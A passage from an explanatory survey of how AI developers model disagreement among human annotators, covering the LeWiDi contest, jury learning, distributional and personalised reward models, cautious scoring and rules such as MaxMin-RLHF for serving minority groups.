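| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 / 0.316 | 0.422 / 0.518 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.080 / 0.362 | 0.983 / 3.231 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.124 / 0.345 | 0.233 / 0.595 |

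For irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual annotators' labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The two small datasets look much easier, but the same four people had labelled nearly everything in them and had written explanations of their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations. A platform with thousands of annotators will rarely have either advantage.

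Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, and no model can reliably predict a label that the annotator might not repeat. Small panels also make the distributions uncertain. The irony score of 0.422 means that the predicted share of annotators who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average, but a typical item had only about five annotators. If half of all people found a reply ironic, the share in random panels of five would differ from that by 19 points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the population's share would score poorly on such items.

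The overall winner, Opt-ICL, used a language model trained on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators often disagreed, and then on each contest dataset. Its prompt included as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit. The system by Ignatev and colleagues, which used ten labels per annotator, came second. The third-place system was a much smaller model, related to BERT and trained on pairs of texts and annotators. It won the individual-label task on both small datasets. All three systems derived their label distributions from their predictions for individual annotators, so developers who only want soft labels may still benefit from keeping a record of who gave each label.

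How systems rank depends on how they are scored. Suppose one model misses each of four ratings by one point, while another gets three exactly right and misses the fourth by five. The second model has the lower error rate (25% against 100%), but the first has the smaller average error (1 point against 1.25). *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compared five annotator-aware models under the same conditions and found that their ranking changed with the metric. Even on a single metric, no model was consistently best across the four datasets.

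Earlier editions of the contest scored predictions with cross-entropy, which gives even a perfect prediction 0.67 on an item that splits 60–40, but 0 on a unanimous one. The 2025 contest replaced it with measures of distance that are 0 for every perfect prediction. A developer choosing a model should therefore decide first which mistakes matter. Routing contested comments to a moderator requires a good estimate of the split, while personalising a filter requires the right answer for each user.

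### Demographics or past labels?

Jury seats usually specify demographic groups, so it matters how well those groups predict a person's judgements. Gordon and colleagues retrained their model without annotator identifiers, leaving it only the comment and the annotator's groups. Group information reduced the average error from the standard model's 0.90 to 0.81, and adding the identifiers reduced it further to 0.61.

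The LeWiDi results support this. An annotator's past labels greatly improved Opt-ICL's predictions on every dataset, while demographics made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity did help a smaller model that had no past labels in its input. These results are compatible because past labels already reflect whatever a person's background contributes to their judgements, so demographics add little once a model has the labels.

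*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tested a wider range of personal information, using what Reddit users had revealed about themselves in their posts. Demographics predicted a user's verdicts on other people's behaviour better than any other type of disclosure. But five of the user's past comments, chosen for their similarity to the case being judged, predicted the verdicts better still. Adding many more comments made the predictions worse.

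All the annotators in the LeWiDi test data had also appeared in the training data, but a deployed system has to serve people who are not in its training data. In *PERSEVAL*, Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) therefore separated the annotators who supply training data from the users whose judgements the model must predict. They tested two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, on five datasets covering irony, hate speech, offensive language and chatbot safety. Telling the model to answer as someone with the user's demographic traits improved the overall score in five of eight comparisons. Giving it five of the user's own labels, without any traits, improved the score in seven of ten.

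On hate speech, for example, Llama's F1 fell from 0.593 to 0.515 when it was prompted to impersonate the user's demographic groups. It rose to 0.626 with five of the user's labels and to 0.637 with labels and traits together. These results are inconclusive because the comparison prompts contained no examples, so the five labels may have helped partly by demonstrating the task. Five labels from somebody else would have been a useful control. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

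Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer the best defence of demographics. They split a judgement into the average view of the text, a shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile, and a remainder specific to the individual. In three datasets on offensive or unsafe language, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between annotators of the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Adding demographics barely changed how well language models predicted individual judgements.

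The benefit was clearer when Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for all of an item's annotators. If σ² is the variance of the individual remainder and n the number of people, the expected squared error of the average is

error from the model + σ² / n

For one person, the second term can hide a small improvement in the first. In one dataset with 81 annotators per item, the second term shrinks to about a hundredth of its size, so the improvement becomes visible. When language models reasoned about an annotator's demographics before answering, the squared error for the whole population fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

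This may overstate how much the models have learned about groups. Without demographics, a model receives the same input for every annotator, so its answers tend to vary little and their average tends towards 0% or 100% offended. Any information that makes the answers vary could bring the average closer to a realistic split. Wang and colleagues found that models without demographics overestimated agreement. For 37% of the items, these models estimated that fewer than one person in ten would object, but this was true of only 17% of the items. Reasoning about demographics lowered the models' figure to 26%.

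The evidence suggests that a few of a person's own labels predict their judgments better than demographics do. Demographics are a fallback when no labels exist, and they may improve estimates for a whole population, but they are a weak basis for assuming that a given woman or conservative will judge a comment as others in the group do.

### Objections to the jury

One objection is that 20 ratings are too few to model anyone. Jury learning supplements them with ratings from similar people, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can rely on those too much. It might then make an unusual annotator look like a typical member of their groups, which would erase the dissent the method is meant to preserve. They reply that the average error stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 across the racial groups they reported, even though the groups ranged from 424 to 9,087 annotators. That is reassuring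 about groups, but an average over hundreds of people can hide large errors for the few with unusual views. A platform could check for such errors by asking some annotators to rate more comments and comparing their ratings with the model's predictions.

Another objection is that defining seats by identity, as in a jury with "two Black seats", seems to invite the ecological fallacy of treating a group average as a fact about each member. Gordon and colleagues respond that they predict individuals, not groups. Their interface also shows where each juror falls within the range of their group, and the repeated draws show whether the verdict depends on which members are drawn. This answers the statistical complaint reasonably well, but it doesn't make demographic categories a good way to find differing views. The small shares of variation that Wang and colleagues measured suggest that reallocating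 seats by a single trait will mostly affect borderline comments.

One could instead fill seats from clusters of annotators who agree with one another, as the method of Belay and colleagues would allow. That would capture more of the actual disagreement and avoid collecting sensitive details such as sexual orientation, which a data breach could expose. But because the clusters have no names, a community would struggle to debate how many seats each deserves, the way it can debate whether women should have half the seats in cases about harassment. A community may also have reasons to seat a group that are unrelated to prediction. Many of the moderators gave extra seats to the groups targeted by the sample comments because those groups had relevant experience or had suffered past harm.

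The most serious objection is that whoever composes the jury decides the outcome. Gordon and colleagues concede that someone could exclude a group on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A company could also avoid responsibility for a contested decision by presenting it as the jury's. They answer that every classifier already has a jury, made up of the people who labelled its training data, and that an explicit choice is at least open to criticism. They want companies to publish their juries' composition and let outsiders try alternatives. They compare this to the procedure in US courts for challenging the improper removal of a juror.

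The reply is sound, but publication alone gives the people affected no say. In jury learning, one person can choose the whole jury, whereas opposing sides in a US court contest who sits on it. The jurors also don't see the comment or talk to each other, while court jurors hear the case and deliberate. The moderators who composed the juries in the study were all under 35, and 12 of the 18 were White. Gordon and colleagues suggest that communities could agree on a composition, which would address the problem better than a more accurate model could.

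A jury can also go out of date as opinions change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) adapts the idea to training language models and proposes replacing jurors continually. In each period, new annotators join by comparing a few pairs of answers, and jurors who have served a set number of periods retire. The system represents each annotator by a set of weights on several fixed, shared reward functions. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger, and so a better sample, but leaves more old opinions in it. The experiments simulated changes in opinion over centuries and drew jurors at random from the relevant period, so they did not test the replacement schedule.

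## How does a reward model represent a spread of preferences?

Jury learning depends on knowing who gave each label, and most preference data don't record it. Distributional reward models don't need this information. They output a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so an answer that some people love and others hate can look different from one that everybody finds acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a standard reward model reduces conflicting judgements to a Borda ranking. They then proposed the distributional approach, which they called distributional preference learning, and built two versions of it.

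### The mean-and-variance version

The simpler version outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve (a normal distribution). The mean is the average value annotators place on the answer, and the standard deviation measures how widely that value varies between annotators.

Annotators never report such scores, so the model has to learn both numbers from their choices. It treats a comparison between answers a and b as one random draw from each curve, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the probability that a wins is

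P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. When an annotator chooses a, the loss is −log P(a preferred to b).

Suppose a divisive answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, while a milder answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The means differ by 0.5, and the denominator is √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.3. The model therefore gives the divisive answer a Φ(0.5/1.3) = 65% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.43 if the annotator chooses the divisive answer and 1.05 if they choose the milder one.

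### The categorical version

A bell curve has only one peak. If an answer is worth 2 to half the annotators and nothing to the other half, a bell curve with the right mean peaks at 1, which is not what the answer is worth to anyone. The categorical version can represent both camps. It fixes a set of evenly spaced levels, ten in the experiments, and estimates the probability p(i | a) that answer a is worth level i. When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

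−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i | a) × p(j | b) × w(i, j)

where w is 1 if level i is higher than level j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. With levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, suppose that answer a has a 40% chance of being worth 0 and a 60% chance of being worth 1, while b has a 20% chance of 0 and an 80% chance of 0.5. Answer a wins whenever it is worth 1, and half of the time when both are worth 0. Its chance of being preferred is 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 64%, which gives a loss of 0.45.

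### How much the text explains

Developers can summarise the spread over a whole dataset with r-squared:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²])

Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across answers, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within an answer. The visible text accounts for a share r² of the total variation in scores, and hidden context accounts for the rest, 1 − r². For the divisive and milder answers alone, the variance of the means is 0.0625 and the average variance within an answer is 0.845, so r² is only about 0.07.

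Collecting comparisons from more annotators gives a better estimate of how much opinions of an answer vary, but it does not reduce this spread. Similarly, tossing a coin ten thousand times gives a precise estimate of the chance of heads but does not make the next toss easier to predict. To reduce the spread, developers would have to give the model some of the hidden context, such as whether the annotator is religious.

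### Cautious scoring

Training a chatbot still requires one number per answer. The obvious choice is the mean, but developers can also use a low percentile, which is called risk-averse scoring. The 1st percentile of a bell curve is μ − 2.326σ, which is −1.79 for the divisive answer and −0.66 for the milder one. The milder answer therefore scores higher, even though the model predicts that 65% of annotators would prefer the other. The result depends on the percentile chosen, and in this example the divisive answer scores higher at any percentile above about the 24th.

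In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested cautious scoring on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in one part of the data and the more harmless reply in the other. The labelling objective is therefore hidden context for a reward model trained on both parts. But the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer the objective from the prompt. To address this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data with the opposite objective.

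The r² of the mean-and-variance model was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the two mixed. The researchers then used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired each with one safe and one harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model, trained on the mixed labels, scored the harmful answer higher.

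| Reward model | Score used | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious rule. When scored by their means, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. With the cautious rule, the categorical model cut the rate to 13.4%, or 25 prompts, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model.

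The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling objective, not culture. The researchers created a conflict between two known objectives and knew which should take priority on a jailbreak prompt. Cultural disagreements have many overlapping causes, and often neither side is wrong.

### What do annotators disagree about?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the analysis that Xu, Santosh and Plank cited, looked for the causes of disagreement in two ordinary preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were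 contested. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
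| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Annotators disagreed about which of two answers was better, one 356 words long and the other 53. Few developers would call either side mistaken, but this disagreement is very different from the case of the grieving user, where the two possible replies reflect different beliefs. Much of the spread that a reward model would learn from these datasets would reflect tastes in length and layout.

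The percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset, and when three of them independently labelled 50 more from each, their agreement was only moderate (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The annotators were also all fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's were all based in the United States, so the table can't show what would divide annotators across cultures.

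### Can reward models recognise contested pairs?

Standard reward models score pairs of answers that annotators disagree on much as they score pairs that annotators agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when no annotator opposed the majority, and by 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The difference was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

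The paper's own mean-and-variance model uses more of what annotators reported. It counts a difference of less than 0.5 between the two draws as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the curves until the probability of each outcome matches the share of annotators who gave that response. For the divisive and milder answers above, the model would predict that 22% of annotators strongly prefer the divisive one, 28% slightly prefer it, 28% see a tie, 16% slightly prefer the milder one and 6% strongly prefer it. During training, the model also allows for people judging similar answers alike, which this calculation leaves out. A second, categorical model directly learns the distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5.

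The next table shows how accurately each model predicts annotators' choices and how well it detects strongly contested pairs. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair annotators agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
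|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with bands | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical, from ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The researchers treated a small gap between the Bradley-Terry model's scores as a sign of disagreement, but this predicted disagreement slightly worse than guessing. The distributional models did better, though even the best ranked the wrong pair as more contested about a third of the time. They may be accurate enough to choose which pairs should get extra annotators, but they are too unreliable to replace annotators.

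Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt named a winner in 73% of the pairs annotators agreed on and 76% of the pairs they strongly disagreed on. Some judges also have consistent biases. Zhang and colleagues used their categorical model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. For 21 of them, some models answered and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favoured answering. In six ambiguous cases, a model asked the user what they meant, and it lost five of them. A chatbot that asked the grieving user whether faith was important to them might be penalised in the same way. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. That would make the tests fairer, but somebody would still need to test how models handle those prompts.

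### Newer distributional models

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test against human ratings. Its reward model uses diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. A small network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a score, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several because the model does not assume any particular shape for the spread.

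One test compared these scores with HelpSteer2's individual ratings, here on a scale from 0 to 4. It measured the average distance probability would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For helpfulness the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for predicting the dataset's overall distribution every time. For correctness it was 0.85 compared with 1.02, though predicting the overall distribution did slightly better on two other measures. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, so the model often predicts a division where the annotators showed none. The test did not include bell-curve or categorical models, so it can't establish that diffusion represents disagreement better than they do.

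On benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the right answer, the flexible shape made little difference. The diffusion model averaged 66.2%, and a bell-curve model of the same size averaged 66.1%. A single-score model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 76.9%, although the researchers warn that this comparison is unequal because the training data differed.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical model that gets its probabilities from a language model's own predictions of a rating. The paper also uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality. Without those labels, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for GPT-4o. The paper argues that such a model can represent disagreement between annotators, but accuracy scores can't confirm this.

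Disagreement can also improve a model that outputs only one score. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement among MultiPref's four annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. This raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Developers who only want better average scores may therefore not need a distribution.

### Does a comparison reveal the spread?

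In the worked example, swapping the two standard deviations would leave the predicted preference at 65%, because the formula uses only the sum of their squares, but the cautious rule would pick the other answer. Comparisons between just two answers therefore can't show which one is divisive. The model has to estimate each answer's spread from comparisons with other answers and from similar texts, and its estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curves and on the draws being independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues left open the question of when their method estimates the spread accurately.

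Comparisons between answers can't determine the scale of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes none of the predicted choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer, called anchors, are enough to determine it. Each anchor records whether the answer's worth exceeds a threshold. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

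In the experiments, a bell-curve model without anchors performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. With anchors, one version trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. But on PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, it scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. For two of the other training datasets, the best anchored model beat Bradley-Terry by about two points on PPE-P. The anchors came from other reward models or language-model judges, which gave one verdict per answer. These verdicts added information about quality but none about human disagreement, so the gains are weak evidence that the model had learned how people differ.

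Even a correct estimate of the spread would not explain why annotators disagree. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that anonymous forced choices can't show whether people have lasting differences, are wavering, or have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same annotators twice would help. In the grieving user's 70–30 split, two different annotators will disagree 42% of the time. One person's two answers will differ just as often if everyone wavers with the same 70–30 odds, but never if everyone's preference is fixed. Letting annotators abstain would show how many have no preference. The method assumes that annotators don't simply repeat their first answer from memory, and the paper tests it only on simulated data.

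### The cost of caution

Cautious scoring has also helped in some newer tests, but by less. Wang and colleagues scored answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved the choice of the best answer by at most 0.38 percentage points. Letting the model skip the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where its predictions were least certain helped more, raising its accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. The spread may therefore be more useful for deciding when to ask a person than for choosing an answer automatically.

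Fang and colleagues also found that using lower percentiles to select answers led to better ones, but they measured quality with another reward model that gives each answer a single score. The result supports using caution to protect against a reward model's errors, but it doesn't establish that caution serves people with different values better.

A cautious scoring rule can even hurt the people it might seem to protect. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean value of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while leaving it out has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Even if these figures are exact, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean gives 0.4 for mentioning the grant and 0.64 for leaving it out, so leaving it out scores higher. Using the 1st percentile of a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation penalises mentioning the grant more, scoring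 it −7.3 although no student values it below 0. Both rules penalise this answer because a minority gains so much from it, which widens the spread.

The same penalty favours bland answers. A reply that neither offends nor comforts the grieving user has a narrow spread, so a cautious rule may rank it above both the religious reply and the secular one. That trade-off is sensible when the wide spread comes from a risk of serious harm, but a poor one when it comes from differences in faith or taste.

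Separate curves for each reply don't show who prefers which, so a developer can't use them to give each user the better reply. The secular and religious replies could have identical curves whether the same people like both or each appeals to a different group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps some of this information by learning a small set of complete reward functions instead of a curve for each answer. One function might score religious replies highly, and another secular ones. The method needs no annotator identities or predefined groups, so it doesn't link the functions to particular people. A developer would still need information about the user or their group to know which function suits someone who has just written, "I'm struggling with a loss."

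## What should a model do when groups prefer different answers?

Suppose a developer knows that 70% of users would prefer a secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" and 30% a religious one. The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should write. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible aims.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. Developers can exclude some answers on other grounds, such as safety. The model might tell the grieving user that grief usually eases with time, suggest talking to friends and mention that many people find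 comfort in prayer. This approach suits a question such as whether assisted dying should be legal, but the grieving user may not want a survey of outlooks. If developers define "reasonable" too broadly, the model will present a well-established fact as one view among several.

A steerable model takes a prompt and a stated attribute, such as a faith or a political philosophy, and must give an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. If the user mentions their church, the model writes a religious reply. If the message contains no such attribute, the model must ask for one, use information from earlier conversations or fall back on a default.

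A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population prefers a secular reply and 30% a religious one, the model writes them in those proportions. Sorensen and colleagues had in mind uses such as simulating a population or trying out a survey. The approach works badly for serving users. If the model picks a reply without knowing who is asking, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of users get the kind they prefer, compared with 70% if everyone gets the secular reply.

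Each aim also requires deciding whose judgements count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a separate choice between the whole population, a country and a subgroup. The range of reasonable replies may differ between Brazil and France, and the survey identifies a gap in research on models that present the range for a particular group.

### Majority, average or worst-off group?

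If every user has to get the same reply, the developer needs a rule for choosing it. The utilities below are hypothetical.

| Reply | Utility to secular users (70%) | Utility to religious users (30%) | Average utility | Utility to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular only | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Secular, with a sentence on faith | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Equal space for both | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |

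Majority rule selects the secular reply, which 70% of users prefer to either alternative. Maximising average utility selects the reply with a sentence on faith. Maximising the utility of the worse-off group selects the reply that gives both outlooks equal space. Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's utilities together, also selects the reply with a sentence on faith. It rules out the secular reply because a single utility of zero makes the product zero.

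The worst-off-group rule protects minorities, but it ignores group size. It would still select the third reply if religious users made up only 1% of the total, leaving the other 99% with a reply that scores four points below their favourite. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, since splitting off a small group with unusual tastes can change which group is worst off.

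A developer can't tell from ordinary preference data which reply this rule would select, because the data don't record how strongly people feel. Slightly richer data would help. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the time an annotator takes to choose can give some indication of how strongly they feel.

### Training for the worst-off group

The best-known method for protecting minorities comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It trains one language model π to maximise

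min over groups u of E[r(u)] − β × KL(π ‖ starting model)

where E[r(u)] is the average score that group u's reward model gives to π's answers. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

The method infers the groups from annotators' choices. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that gives their choices the highest probability. It then retrains each reward model on its annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Developers need to know who made each choice and must set the number of groups in advance, but they don't need demographic data. When training the language model, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

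Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on annotators simulated by GPT-4 with assigned preferences. A single reward model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices when the two groups were equally large, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group outnumbered it ten to one. For one pair of groups, a language model trained with MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Training with a single reward model gave 56% and 52% when the groups were equal, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the data was ten to one. The equal-group result is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal groups. Its eight-point advantage there for the second group amounts to about four prompts, since the test used only 50.

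MaxMin-RLHF is supposed to help small groups, but they supply the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs much worse when the groups are unequal in size. SharedRep-RLHF learns traits that the groups share, so a small group's reward model can draw on everyone's choices, and it did better than MaxMin-RLHF in almost all the experiments. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

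Comparing the groups' scores is also problematic, because Bradley-Terry scores only place answers relative to one another. Annotators' choices therefore can't establish the zero point of a group's scale. Adding 5 to all the religious users' utilities in the table would change none of their preferences. But the worse-off group's utilities for the three replies would become 5, 9 and 6, and the rule would select the second reply instead of the third.

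One remedy is to compare the groups' losses instead of their utility levels. Xu and colleagues propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much a minority loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. If the three replies are the only options, the religious users' regrets are 7, 3 and 0, and the secular users' are 0, 1 and 4. The second reply has the smallest maximum regret (3), and adding a constant to either group's utilities doesn't change this. Comparing regrets is still valid only if a point is worth the same to both groups.

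*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction during training. The standard procedure generates several answers and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds their average. The modified version compares an answer's score with past rewards for the same preference group, so a group whose scores run low doesn't lose influence. It learned faster and reached higher rewards than the standard procedure. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies the choice of rule earlier, during data collection, using a measure of welfare across simulated personas to decide whose feedback to collect next.

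### Inferring preferences from a few choices

A chatbot can avoid some compromises by giving different users different replies. To do this without asking about their religion or politics, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that describes one user's tastes. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a bell curve of plausible values for z. The reward model then scores each answer given z. Training maximises

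E[log P(user's choice | answers, z)] − β × KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's curve and p is a standard bell curve, the same for everyone. The first term favours accurate predictions. The second keeps each user close to the common curve unless their choices justify a departure. A distributional reward model can indicate that users disagree about a religious reply, while z is meant to indicate which side this user is on.

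In one test, each simulated user cared about either helpfulness or honesty. The method predicted 74.8% of their choices, while Bradley-Terry predicted 49.8%. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed, so a model that treats everyone alike could hardly do better than chance.

The method can also fail without an obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder often ends up giving every user the same z, because the reward model can predict many choices from the text alone and ignoring z reduces the KL penalty to zero. To fix this, they invent an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices, then train the encoder to give the two mirror-image values of z. The table shows how often each method predicted simulated users' choices with the same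 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Simulated users | Bradley-Terry | Variational preference learning | With mirrored users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, who disagree about cats and dogs | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, each valuing a different quality | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, the original method did not use z at any penalty strength tested, and it did no better than a model that treats all users the same.

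Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of shared prototypes. Every user has an ideal point, and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it:

ideal point = w(1) × p(1) + … + w(K) × p(K)

P(a preferred to b) = h(distance(b)² − distance(a)²)

All users share the prototypes p(k), but each user has their own weights w(k), which add up to 1. The function h turns the difference between the squared distances into a probability. Suppose a secular prototype lies at 0 on a line and a religious one at 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal point of 0.2. If the secular reply lies at 0.1 and the religious one at 0.9, their squared distances from the ideal point are 0.01 and 0.49. If h is the σ function from the Bradley-Terry loss, the user has a σ(0.48) = 62% chance of preferring the secular reply. For a new user, the system has to learn only the weights.

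When Chen and colleagues created two groups artificially by adding colour filters to pictures, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single-preference model. On real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement, because the annotators followed a strict rubric and the project kept only those who agreed with its researchers.

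Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used data from 854 real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and PRISM, an international dataset of conversations focused on values and controversy. They kept only the comparisons on which several language-model judges disagreed, then compared methods based on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

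| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, not personalised | 68.3% | 64.3% |

The ordinary reward model had an advantage because it could also learn from users who had made too few choices for personalisation. A developer could train on those users too, so the result still suggests that personalisation may reduce accuracy overall. Ryan and colleagues' own method has a language model suggest possible reasons for each of a user's choices, keep those that help predict other choices, and write a description of the user. Adding these descriptions to the ordinary reward model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

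Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate on user-specific preferences in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and people's ratings of personalised answers. But the raters agreed only moderately with one another, and they weren't the users the answers were meant for.

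### Consulting models of communities

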